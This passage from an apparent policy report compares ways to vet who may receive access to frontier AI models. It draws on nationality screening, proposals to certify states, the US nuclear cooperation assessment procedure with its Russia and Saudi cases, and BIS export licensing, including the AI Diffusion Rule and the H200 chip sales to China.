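The June 2026 licence requirement treated nationality as decisive, which works badly. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 applicants are citizens of a hostile state and that 10 of the 20 diverters are among them. These citizens are nine times as likely as other applicants to be diverters, but refusing all 100 stops only 10 diverters and turns away 90 honest people. The vetting in the earlier example stopped 18 diverters and turned away 49 honest people.

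Those figures are also invented, and they make the nationality test look better than it is because diverters can adapt. A foreign intelligence service that knows the rule can recruit a citizen of another country, but most honest applicants can't change their citizenship. Over time, the test would catch fewer diverters and just as many innocent people.

Citizenship is a poor measure of the danger even without such evasion. Under the deemed-export rule, an engineer from a hostile state who becomes a Canadian citizen immediately counts as Canadian, even though the engineer's intentions, relatives and former employers are the same.

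The best argument for considering nationality is that a government may be able to threaten its citizens or order them to cooperate. An assessor can check for this pressure more directly by asking who employs the applicant, where they live, and whether they have obligations to a foreign military or intelligence service. Nationality might reasonably prompt these questions, but honest applicants from some countries will then wait longer and disclose more than their colleagues. The assessor therefore needs evidence that the extra questions identify applicants who are exposed to such pressure.

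### Certifying states

An assessor also needs to consider the state where the recipient works. If its government punishes misuse, inspects laboratories and controls re-exports, a recipient there is less likely to pass the model on or lose it. Judging this separately for every application would be slow. Under two international proposals, an outside body would assess each state once.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify jurisdictions rather than companies or individual AI projects. A state would qualify by regulating AI within its borders to an agreed minimum standard. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to export specialised chips and other AI inputs to those states. Companies in an uncertified state would lose customers, which would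 give their government a reason to regulate.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, makes chips the main incentive. An International AI Agency, which he models on the nuclear inspectorate, would certify each state's rules for the most powerful models, and states without a certificate could not import advanced chips. The national rules would grow stricter in four areas:

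- risk assessments before large training runs, and perhaps official approval
- protection of the weights against thieves, and eventually against other states
- usage reports and inspections at large data centres
- independent tests before release, after which a regulator could refuse permission

Belfield thinks this could work because chips are physical and few companies make them. He says many steps in the supply chain have only one to three firms, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide. He assumes that leading models will keep needing huge amounts of computing power, and accepts that his proposals would make much less sense if better algorithms, or training across many sites, changed that. He also expects the institutions to take years or decades to build.

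Controlling access to chips would give the agency little influence over a state that only wants to use finished models. Training a leading model takes a vast data centre, but a recipient of the weights can run a copy on far fewer chips, perhaps ones it already owns. A gatekeeper would therefore have to require the same certificate for access to the models themselves, for example by sending weights only to certified states. It would still have to vet the recipient, because a company can be badly run even in a well-run country.

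Aviation is the more encouraging precedent. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well states supervise their airlines, and the US regulator makes its own assessments. If the US regulator finds a state's supervision inadequate, that state's airlines cannot open new routes to the United States. This shows that one body can judge another country's regulator without inspecting every aircraft, and can attach a commercial penalty to its judgment. However, aviation inspectors work from detailed technical standards and decades of accident reports, which AI inspectors would not have.

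The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering, is the more cautionary example. Its reviewers score a state's laws separately from how well those laws work in practice, because a government can pass good laws and rarely prosecute anyone. It also publishes lists of states with serious weaknesses, and banks elsewhere may then delay or refuse payments for honest customers in those countries. A certificate for AI could repeat the unfairness of nationality screening on a larger scale if gatekeepers used it to judge everyone in the country. To earn a certificate, a state should have to provide its legislation, the names of its inspectors, their reports, and a case in which they made a company stop.

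## The nuclear procedure for reviewing a transfer

US law requires the State Department to assess nuclear cooperation agreements, which are called 123 agreements after section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. A country must sign one before American companies can export reactors or nuclear fuel to it. The United States has 26 of them, covering 50 countries, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Two Senate Democrats push last-ditch effort to block Saudi nuclear deal* (2026).

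The procedure is the most complete precedent for the assessments now proposed for AI. Nuclear law specifies who writes the assessment, which questions it must address and who receives it before the decision. None of this had been settled for AI when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026.

### From negotiation to approval

The State Department negotiates the agreement with technical help from the Energy Department, which must also consent to the text. They consult the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the independent agency that licenses civilian reactors. The text has to meet nine criteria, which section 123 sets out at length. In short:

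1. Safeguards stay on everything transferred, and on nuclear material made with it, for as long as the recipient controls it.
2. A state without nuclear weapons accepts IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material, whoever supplied it.
3. The recipient uses nothing it receives for nuclear explosives or any other military purpose.
4. The United States can demand its exports back if a state without nuclear weapons tests a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards.
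5. The recipient passes nothing on without US consent.
6. The recipient protects the material against theft.
7. The recipient does not enrich or reprocess the material without US approval.
8. The recipient stores plutonium and highly enriched uranium only where the United States has agreed to it.
9. The same conditions cover any plant or material that the recipient makes with sensitive American technology.

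Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel. Both can produce material for a power station or a bomb, so the law requires separate approval for them.

The State Department then writes the Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement (NPAS). *Release of GAO-09-743R, U.S.-Russia Nuclear Agreement* (Aloise, 2009), a review for Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that the department checks the text against the nine criteria and judges whether the safeguards and other controls are adequate to keep American help out of weapons and other military projects. The NPAS is unclassified but has a classified annex summarising the relevant intelligence. The department must consult the Director of National Intelligence on the annex.

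The Secretaries of State and Energy send all this to the President, and the NRC gives its views in a separate letter. To approve the agreement, the President must determine that it will promote the common defence and security and will not pose an unreasonable risk to them. The law doesn't define an unreasonable risk, but because it requires some benefit to security, a President can accept some danger of proliferation in return for that benefit. The risk formula for AI doesn't include such a benefit.

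Congress then has 90 days to review the agreement. The foreign affairs committees consult with the administration for the first 30 days and consider the agreement during the other 60. Only days of "continuous session" count, which excludes any recess of more than three days. Afterwards the agreement can take effect unless Congress has enacted a joint resolution of disapproval. The President can veto that resolution, so opponents of an agreement he wants need two-thirds of both houses to block it.

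The default is reversed for an agreement that fails one of the nine criteria. The President can exempt the agreement from a criterion by finding that applying it would seriously prejudice US nonproliferation aims or otherwise endanger the common defence and security. But the Arms Control Association, a campaign group in Washington, explains that the agreement then fails unless Congress votes to approve it. In 2008 Congress approved such an agreement with India, which has nuclear weapons and does not accept inspections at all its facilities.

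Aloise notes that each export under an approved agreement still needs a license, for which the NRC, and in some cases the Energy Department, must decide independently that the export would not harm national security. A recipient that wants to reprocess American fuel or send it to another country has to ask for consent at that point. The State Department can write a new NPAS if it thinks consent might contribute significantly to proliferation. The government can therefore approve an agreement with a country without assessing every future shipment, and can still refuse any of them.

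### How the IAEA checks the recipient's promises

An NPAS would be mostly guesswork if nobody could check what the recipient did afterwards. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state declares all its nuclear material to the IAEA, and inspectors compare its records with their own measurements. For each site they calculate

**material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

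Suppose a plant holds 100 kg of plutonium in January, then receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg during the year. It should have 90 kg left. If inspectors measure 81 kg in December, either 9 kg is missing or a measurement is wrong. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and it aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month. Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits.

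The calculation works only for material that inspectors know about. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme before 1991 while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites. The IAEA and its members responded with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information about a state's nuclear work and access to more places. It is voluntary, and the nine criteria don't mention it.

### The assessment of Russia

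President George W. Bush sent Congress an agreement with Russia on 13 May 2008. Some members, worried about Russia's past conduct and weak export controls, asked GAO to examine how the agencies had prepared the NPAS and its annex. Aloise's review covers only the process, so it doesn't establish whether the assessment was right about Russia.

The agencies had no formal guidelines for consulting each other. Officials attributed this partly to lack of practice, since the United States had negotiated few new agreements in recent years and most older ones had caused no controversy.

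One result was that the NRC's commissioners relied on a draft of the classified annex when they voted on the agreement. The State Department had sent it to them on 8 April, and it wasn't marked as a draft. They voted unanimously for the agreement on 29 April and learned only later that the annex wasn't the final version. GAO compared the two versions and found that the final one contained significant amounts of new text and left out some information from the draft. The NRC received the final version on 31 July, eleven weeks after the agreement had gone to Congress. The commissioners decided not to vote again. One of them told GAO that the changes would not have altered his vote, but that he was concerned about the integrity of the process.

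The intelligence agencies had too little time to review the annex. The National Intelligence Council, which works for the intelligence director, received a draft on 5 February and had until 15 February to collect comments from five other agencies. Officials said the draft was poorly sourced, which made it slow to verify. They sent mostly technical comments and had no time to work out whether the draft had missed an important issue.

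That was probably the most serious failure, because readers of a finished assessment can rarely tell what is missing from it. The State Department replied that the comments had not arrived until 4 March and that nobody had asked for an extension.

The annex also covered sensitive issues that NRC officials said they had not heard of. The NRC would later have to decide on individual export licences for Russia, and its officials doubted they would get the intelligence they needed.

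The agencies rushed because the administration, according to State Department officials, wanted 90 days of continuous session before Congress adjourned ahead of the November elections. Aloise cites a Congressional Research Service estimate that the expected adjournment date would have been only the 77th day. If that estimate was right, the agencies were likely to miss the deadline even if they hurried.

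The agreement failed instead because of Russia's military action in Georgia, which led Bush to withdraw his finding on 8 September, ending the review. President Obama resubmitted the agreement in May 2010. According to GAO's *2010 Resubmission of the U.S.-Russia Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2010), he had concluded that the situation in Georgia was no longer an obstacle and that Russia's cooperation over Iran justified going ahead. Both decisions depended more on relations with Russia than on the NPAS.

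GAO made recommendations in 2009 and 2010 and later recorded what the agencies had done in response. The following table combines that follow-up with GAO's *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Agreement* (2009), which tracks the 2009 recommendations.

| GAO's recommendation | Result |
|---|---|
| Clarify each agency's role | The State Department set out the steps and the documents each office would get, but left the intelligence director's role unclear |
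| Write down the procedure | Done in August 2010, three months after Obama had resubmitted the agreement |
| Give the NRC enough time and the final documents | The NRC asked for at least two weeks in 2010 and got them, and the State Department labelled its drafts |
| Let the intelligence agencies see the final version | Congress stepped in with a law in January 2012 |
| Make sure that conflicting views get proper consideration | Not done; in 2014 State Department officials said the existing procedures were sufficient |

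The 2012 law requires the intelligence director to add a separate analysis of the recipient country's nuclear export controls to each NPAS. This partly makes up for a weakness in the procedure. The State Department both negotiates the agreement and writes the assessment, and officials who have spent years on a deal have a reason to find it safe. The recommendation on conflicting views, the one GAO closed as not implemented, addressed the same problem.

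### The agreement with Saudi Arabia

The US and Saudi energy ministers signed a 123 agreement on 20 and 22 July 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*. The agreement would last 30 years and let American companies supply reactors. Saudi Arabia's intentions are unusually uncertain because Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has said that his country would seek nuclear weapons if Iran obtained them.

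Saudi Arabia has had comprehensive IAEA safeguards since 2009 but has not concluded an Additional Protocol (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In the defence act for 2020, Congress restricted the submission of an NPAS for any country without the protocol, according to *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) from AGSI, a think tank on the Gulf states. Since an agreement can't go to Congress without an NPAS, this would have stopped the Saudi deal, but the President can waive the restriction. The administration sent Congress a report on the planned agreement, a sign that it had relaxed its demand for the protocol, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Saudi Deal Said to Loosen Nonproliferation Vows*. The administration submitted the agreement and the NPAS on 24 August.

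The two governments signed a bilateral safeguards agreement in place of the protocol. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) objects that the agreement appears to cover only the sites where the two countries work together. The administration considers it an adequate substitute. IAEA head Rafael Grossi has also called the inspection provisions satisfactory, according to WPXI's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*, an Associated Press report.

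The critics have the better argument, because a state that wanted a bomb would have little reason to build it where its American partners could see it. The bilateral arrangement and the ordinary IAEA inspections would have a good chance of detecting any Saudi diversion of material from a reactor that Americans had helped to build. They would be much less use against a secret plant somewhere else, which is the case the Additional Protocol is meant to cover.

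The other dispute is about enrichment. Trump has said the agreement doesn't allow it. AGSI describes a possible route to it, which depends on a two-year joint study of whether enrichment in Saudi Arabia would be commercially viable. The Arms Control Association says the agreement would permit enrichment up to 20%. That is below weapons grade, but the same equipment can enrich uranium further, and the staff would learn how to run it. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing in its own 2009 agreement.

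Like Anthropic's defence in June, the administration's rests on what the recipient could get elsewhere. Saudi Arabia has long said that it could turn to China or Russia, which have different proliferation standards, according to The Straits Times' *US announces nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio also argues that the deal keeps those countries from building the Saudi programme. If they would supply the same things with weaker conditions, an American refusal could leave the world less safe. But a recipient has an incentive to exaggerate its alternatives during a negotiation, so an assessor would need evidence that a rival supplier was ready to offer the sensitive parts as well as the reactors.

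An administration official told the Associated Press that the agreement contains all the nonproliferation terms that the Atomic Energy Act requires. That may well be true, but an agreement can meet all nine of the Act's criteria and still carry the risks that most worry critics, because the criteria don't require the Additional Protocol or forbid enrichment that the United States has approved.

Outsiders can read the NPAS, but not everything it is supposed to assess. The administration sent Congress two classified letters on how to carry out the agreement. The Arms Control Association thinks the letters probably deal with enrichment. Senators from both parties asked the administration to declassify them, and it declined. Senator Jeff Merkley, who leads the opposition to the deal, has read them and says there is no reason to keep them secret.

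In early December the agreement was close to taking effect. The review period had not started until 14 September, when the Senate returned from its summer recess, and was due to end on 13 December according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency or 14 December according to the Associated Press. Merkley and Senator Edward Markey had introduced a resolution of disapproval. The Senate was about to vote on it, and congressional aides expected a close result. Merkley conceded that the House could not vote before the deadline, and the House has no fast-track procedure to force a vote.

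Even after the deadline, the two governments have to exchange diplomatic letters before the agreement enters into force. Trump insists he won't complete it unless Saudi Arabia recognises Israel, a condition not in the text. Democrats will control both houses from January, and AGSI expects they could make the agreement hard to carry out.

The deal may also affect other recipients. In its 2009 agreement with the Emirates, the United States promised that its later agreements in the Middle East would be no more generous, so the Emirates could now ask for looser terms. An assessment of Saudi Arabia alone would miss this effect. AI developers face a similar problem whenever one customer gets an exception that others can cite.

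### What carries over to AI models

The written assessment is the easiest part of the nuclear procedure to adapt to AI. Reviewers could check a proposed grant of access against published criteria, give their reasons in a public statement and put the intelligence and sensitive test results in a classified annex. A named official would then have to sign a finding.

The rule for exemptions would also be worth copying. A recipient that met every criterion would get access unless someone objected in time. One that failed a criterion would need explicit approval from a body outside the agency that wanted to grant access, so officials could still make exceptions, but not without others knowing.

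The safeguards behind the assessment are much harder to reproduce:

| | Nuclear material | Model weights | Hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an inspector count it? | Yes, by weight | No, copying leaves the original unchanged | The provider can count requests |
| Where is it? | Mostly at large, fixed sites | On any computers with enough memory | In the provider's data centres |
| How does it arrive? | In shipments over many years | In one transfer | One answer at a time |
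| Can the supplier take it back? | It can demand return and stop new shipments | It can't confirm that every copy is gone | It can close the account |
| Who inspects? | The IAEA | No international body | The provider |

The IAEA's calculation would not reveal that someone had copied a model's weights. If someone steals 9 kg of plutonium, the plant has 9 kg less, but if someone copies a file of weights, the owner still has the whole file, so an inspector who compared opening and closing stocks would find nothing missing. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, as Belfield's proposal for an international AI agency assumes, but a full count would not show which models had run on them or where copies had gone.

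Slow deliveries also give a nuclear supplier continuing influence. A power station needs fuel for decades, so a recipient that breaks its promises can lose the next shipment. A recipient of model weights has the whole model on the first day, and could return one copy while keeping another.

Hosted access is closer to the nuclear case and in some ways easier to control, since a provider can close an account far more easily than a state can return a reactor. However, the provider has to inspect its own paying customers. Nuclear suppliers are often private companies too, but the IAEA doesn't depend on them for its measurements.

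The slowness of the nuclear procedure is another obstacle. The Saudi review period will end 144 days after the second minister signed, not counting years of negotiation. Open models are an estimated four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so a review of nearly five months for each closed model would use up most or all of the delay a refusal could cause.

A government could avoid this by adopting the division between agreements and licences. It could assess a foreign state or a large company once, at length, and then decide quickly on each new model. The long assessment would cover the recipient's ownership, security and laws, which change slowly, leaving the quick decision to cover uplift, which changes with every release. To be safe, the standing approval would need a ceiling, such as a level of tested cyber capability, above which the government would have to assess the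 recipient again. Otherwise an approval granted for a modest model would extend to a far more dangerous one a year later.

The quick decisions would need the discipline that was missing in 2008. Officials at the time blamed the lack of written procedures partly on how rarely they made 123 agreements. An AI agency would have so many cases that reviewers might have only days for each. They would also be more likely to approve the wrong version, because developers often change a model and its safeguards up to the day of release. The document the NRC voted on could simply have been marked as a draft, but an AI approval would have to identify the exact weights and safeguards that the testers examined, and lapse if the developer released something else.

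## The export licence procedure for reviewing a transfer

Dual-use export licensing covers items with both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools, encryption software and advanced chips. It produces tens of thousands of short assessments, each about a single transaction, whereas the nuclear procedure produces a few long assessments of whole countries. Export licensing is therefore the closer model for an agency that would have to make frequent decisions about AI.

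### From application to decision

The exporter first classifies the item by looking for its entry on the Commerce Control List. If in doubt, it can ask BIS, which is supposed to answer within 14 days. The entry gives the reasons for the control, such as national security or missile technology, and these determine which destinations require a licence. Even an item with no entry can require a licence because of its buyer or intended use, for example if the buyer is on the Entity List (BIS's blacklist) or plans to use the item in a missile.

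Under *Part 750*, its regulation on processing licences, BIS reviews an application by considering the item, its end use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence. It can decide alone or refer the case to other departments. The Defense Department concentrates on national security and regional stability, and the Energy Department on nuclear proliferation. The State Department covers national security, nuclear proliferation, missiles, terrorism, sanctions and policing equipment. It also chairs specialist groups for missile, nuclear, and chemical and biological cases.

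A department can recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. To recommend denial, it has to give reasons and cite both the statute and the regulation behind them. If it misses the deadline, BIS treats it as having no objection.

When departments disagree, the case can go up through three committees and finally to the President. The steps add up to exactly the 90 days that the regulation allows:

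| Step | Days | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| BIS checks the application and refers it | 9 | 9 |
| Departments send recommendations | 30 | 39 |
| Chair of the Operating Committee decides | 14 | 53 |
| A department may appeal | 5 | 58 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy votes | 11 | 69 |
| A department may appeal | 5 | 74 |
| Export Administration Review Board votes | 11 | 85 |
| A department may appeal to the President | 5 | 90 |

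Only a Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, can appeal a case to the advisory committee, and only the head of a department can appeal it further. These limits should discourage trivial disputes. But officials told GAO that some cases that licensing and reviewing officials could have settled still went to the committees, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025).

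The review can take longer than 90 days because the clock stops while BIS waits for the applicant to answer questions, for a foreign government to give assurances, or for officials to check the recipient abroad. Although a department's failure to respond counts in the exporter's favour, the regulation doesn't treat an application as approved if BIS misses the deadline, so the exporter has to keep waiting.

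Before denying a licence, BIS must tell the applicant the legal basis and, as far as national security permits, the specific reasons. It must also name any changes that would make BIS reconsider, and an official the applicant can talk to. The applicant then has 20 days to respond. An organisation that Lutnick left off the June list of Mythos 5 recipients got no comparable explanation or opportunity to respond.

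An approved licence covers only the items, uses and parties named in the application, and it is void from the start if the applicant lied about something important. Departments often attach conditions, for example on sending technology to China. GAO recommended that BIS consult the other departments before removing conditions they had agreed on, even those BIS thinks are redundant. According to GAO, the Commerce Department accepted the recommendation.

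A licence to release technology to a company normally covers the company's regular foreign employees, unless a condition excludes them. If BIS had applied this rule to AI models, approving a company would have covered most of its staff without a separate check of each person's nationality.

### Volumes, times and refusals

BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, averaging 62 days each, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. BIS notes that this is well under 90 days and close to the 2024 average of 60, despite a 43-day government shutdown. But in fiscal 2023 the average was 38 days for nearly 38,000 applications, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

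Exporters describe longer waits. Transport Topics cites a semiconductor industry sample in which licences for chips going to allies like Canada and Japan took 76 days on average in the first half of 2025. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China industry survey* (2026) reports that some applications had been pending for one to two years, and that only 30% of respondents thought BIS largely kept to its own procedures and timelines. These groups want faster approvals and survey the companies with the most contentious exports. Both accounts could still be true, because an average for processed applications leaves out those BIS hasn't decided.

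Staffing may be part of the reason. A July letter to the head of BIS, posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), attributes major delays to the Commerce Department's loss of roughly 20% of its staff. By comparison, Britain closed 66% of its standard licence applications within 20 working days in early 2026, according to the UK government's *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026), though it handles about a third as many applications as the United States.

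BIS approved 85% of applications in fiscal 2023, the latest year for which an overall rate seems to be available. The other 15% includes both denials and applications that BIS returned without a decision, so the approval rate doesn't show how many it refused.

Policy can change the outcome even when the procedure stays the same. BIS says the Biden administration granted over 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, while the Trump administration granted 16 new ones in the last nine months of 2025. The companies can't have become dangerous enough to explain that drop. The Trump administration calls the earlier approvals rubber-stamping, but whichever policy was right, a licence decision depends on how much risk a government will accept as well as what its reviewers learn about the recipient.

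The reviewers also learn most of this from documents. In fiscal 2025 BIS carried out only 54 pre-licence checks, about one for every 560 applications. In these checks, officials look into a foreign recipient before approval. Most applications are probably routine enough not to need one. BIS did far more checks after delivery, but a copy of a model's weights can't be recovered if a later check finds a problem.

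### What the international regimes add

Governments coordinate their export controls through informal groups. The 42-member Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. The 35-member Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) covers missiles, drones and their parts. Similar groups exist for nuclear exports and for chemical and biological materials.

Wassenaar members agree on a common list of items to control, and each writes the list into its own law. They also tell each other about certain refusals, so that a buyer turned down in one country can't quietly get the same thing from another. But each government decides its own cases and isn't bound by another member's refusal.

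The MTCR goes further towards setting criteria. Its members apply a strong presumption of denial to transfers of any complete rocket or drone that can carry 500 kg for at least 300 km. For other items, they consider the recipient's missile and space programmes, how much the transfer would help the recipient build a delivery system for weapons of mass destruction, and whether the recipient's promises about end use are credible. These resemble the questions about uplift and the recipient in an AI assessment. The exporting state again makes the decision, and no central body can overrule it.

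BIS reports that US allies' controls on chipmaking equipment still don't match US controls, which leaves gaps. A shared list for AI models would also be hard to agree on, because Wassenaar works by consensus and Russia is a member. China, which publishes many of the best open-weight models, is not a member. A smaller group of states with leading developers could agree more easily, but it would have no control over the open models that set the baseline.

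### Clearing a recipient in advance

BIS can also approve a recipient before reviewing any particular shipment. Under the validated end-user programme, approved companies can receive certain dual-use items without a licence for each delivery, as Miller & Chevalier's *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid year update* (2026) explains. A committee of several departments has 30 days to decide, not counting time spent waiting for information. According to the copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile, a department that disagrees can escalate the case as it would for a licence.

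In 2024 BIS added a version for data centres that wanted advanced chips. Applicants had to describe their customers and their physical and digital security, and to accept inspections. An operator would apply once, and its later orders could go through without separate licences. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS abolished this version in November 2026, so there was little time to learn whether it worked.

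The older programme gave Korean- and Taiwanese-owned chip factories in China advance clearance to receive American equipment without individual licences. The Trump administration called this a loophole, published the revocation in September 2025 and removed three facilities from the programme at the end of the year. The factories therefore had about four months to keep ordering. That notice is reasonable for a factory that depends on spare parts, but far too long for a recipient that has started to misuse a model, so a clearance for AI would need a faster way to suspend access.

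### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days, in January 2025. The rule covered chips and the weights of some closed models, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

The threshold was a total of 10²⁶ computational operations used to train the model. About 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed would take nearly five months to perform that many. The rule exempted published weights, as well as any closed model less powerful than the best open one, which served as a rough baseline.

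A computing threshold is useful because a developer can tell whether it applies before training is finished, without testing for dangerous capabilities. But it measures the computing used in training rather than the danger the model poses. A developer with a more efficient method could train a very capable cyber model below the threshold, while a huge model with little knowledge of computer security would still exceed it. The threshold therefore makes more sense as a trigger for an assessment than as a substitute for one.

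The rule sorted countries into three tiers:

- **Top:** the United States and 18 close allies, whose companies could generally receive chips and covered weights without individual licences
- **Middle:** most of the world, with limits on the number of advanced chips
- **Bottom:** countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, where BIS would presume denial

Companies in the middle tier could still get more chips through licences or data-centre clearance, so a recipient's tier determined how much scrutiny it faced but not always whether it got the chips.

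None of this was tried, because BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most of the obligations were due to begin, that it would not enforce the rule. The rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, which caused some confusion. In May 2026 BIS had to issue guidance confirming that an older requirement still applied to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). The formal repeal took effect on 19 November, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

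The replacement brought back some country-based controls. Advanced chips now need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. They are exempt if the recipient is American-owned and the supplier reports its shipments every month.

Elsewhere, the replacement's licence requirement depends on the recipient's customers. It applies to data centres that rent computing power to companies from China and other embargoed countries, starting at the equivalent of roughly 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice that amount without a licence as a small order. WilmerHale adds that if a data centre won't provide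 enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation. This gives suppliers a strong reason to investigate, so BIS doesn't have to do it all itself.

### Selling H200 chips to China

The H200 is an older Nvidia chip for training and running AI models. BIS used to presume that it would deny licence applications to sell the chip to China. Since 15 January 2026, it has reviewed these applications case by case under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), if the exporter meets a list of conditions. The rule also covers AMD's similar MI325X and weaker chips.

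The rule does require independent testing and customer checks, but an independent body tests only the chips:

| Condition | Who supplies the evidence | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| The chips are no more powerful than the application states | The exporter | An independent US laboratory, which tests a sample from every shipment |
| The buyer screens its own customers and blocks military users | The buyer describes its procedures to the exporter | BIS, by any method it chooses |
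| The buyer's site is physically secure | The exporter describes the security | BIS |
| China gets no more than half the computing power shipped to US customers in the same product | The exporter's sales data | BIS |
| Sales to China don't delay US orders | The exporter | BIS |

The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, do the tests there and have no financial stake in the deal beyond its fee. It confirms four specifications, covering processing power, memory and the speed of the chip's connections. The exporter names the laboratory, though BIS can disqualify it at any time and for any reason. The test can take place after BIS grants the licence, as long as the exporter submits the certificate before shipping.

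BIS announced that the rule requires tests of each product's "performance and security", but the rule's text doesn't give the laboratory any security test to perform. A passing certificate therefore shows that the shipment contains the right chips, but not whether the buyer will let the Chinese military use them.

The rule also contains a small control on model weights. A buyer that rents out the chips must agree not to transfer weights trained on them to anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS authorises it. This would be very hard to enforce, because the transfer would just involve copying a file from one computer in China to another.

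By 11 May, BIS had cleared 879,868 of the 3,444,160 chips that Nvidia and AMD had asked to export, according to *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026) from the German news aggregator HeadTopics, which drew on House committee data. It is unclear how many of the rest BIS had denied and how many it had returned or was still reviewing.

The same data raise doubts about how BIS assessed recipients. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Tencent got permission to buy 150,000 chips although the Pentagon had put it on a list of companies linked to China's military in January 2025. The Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD in June 2026, after BIS had approved their purchases. The list doesn't ban exports, and a company's link to the military doesn't prove that the military would get the chips. But two US government departments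 had reached very different views of the same buyer, and the published data don't explain how the reviewers handled the disagreement.

Pressure to approve may have played a part. Three people told The Information that Kessler had pushed his staff to speed up the H200 cases (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). In response to the committee's data, Nvidia said the process took more than half a year and came with strict conditions.

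H200 shipments to China were still negligible in mid-July despite US approval, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China was restricting imports to encourage its companies to buy domestic chips, and that the first H200s entered only in August, under China's own case-by-case licences. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

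About 600,000 H200s were then in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter the mainland (Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites Reuters for the number). US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so BIS considered these chips to have already arrived. With so few in use for most of the year, it is too early to know whether the customer checks keep out military users.

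### Which method could keep pace with AI models

Suppose that a government controls access for 100 recipients and that developers release a new model every four weeks, or 13 a year. The three methods would then compare roughly as follows:

| | Individual licences | Advance clearance | Country tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,300 a year | 100 recipients once, then 13 models a year | About 200 countries once, then 13 models a year |
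| Delay for each new model | About 62 days, at BIS's 2025 average | The time needed to test the model | The time needed to test the model |
| Main source of error | Quick reviews of paperwork | A recipient that changes after approval | Good and bad recipients in the same country |

Individual licences would be too slow. Developers would release two newer models during the 62-day wait for an answer, which would also use up about half of a four-month lead over open-weight models. The number of cases would be manageable at first, since 1,300 a year would be about 4% of what BIS handled in 2025. But 5,000 recipients would generate 65,000 cases a year, more than double BIS's 2025 caseload.

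Reviewing a recipient again for each model isn't necessarily safer either. If a dishonest recipient has a 10% chance of passing each review, and the reviews are independent, it has a 75% chance of getting at least one of the year's 13 models. With a single advance review, it has a 10% chance of getting all 13. The expected number of models is 1.3 in both cases, but if one set of weights is enough to cause the harm, the single review is much safer. As with repeated applications, real reviews aren't independent, so the difference would be smaller. The comparison still suggests that reviewers should spend their time on one thorough investigation of each recipient and update it when something changes.

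Country tiers are the cheapest method and the easiest for companies to plan for. They are also the crudest, with the same faults as screening by nationality. Tiers could reasonably determine how much evidence a recipient has to provide, but not whether it gets a dangerous model.

Advance clearance is therefore the only one of the three that could both examine recipients individually and keep up with frequent releases. It depends on testing each new model quickly, and the H200 rule is a poor guide to how to do that. A laboratory can check a chip's four specifications against a data sheet, and the chip won't gain new abilities after it ships. No such data sheet exists for a model's dangerous capabilities. AISI spent five months building a single cyber range, and a developer can change a model's safeguards overnight. Even if each clearance had a capability ceiling, a model near or above it would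 need a slower review.

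## Judging the quality of an assessment

A quick clearance is only as reliable as the assessment behind it, and a bad assessment can look as thorough as a good one. A reader can use seven tests to tell them apart without repeating the work.

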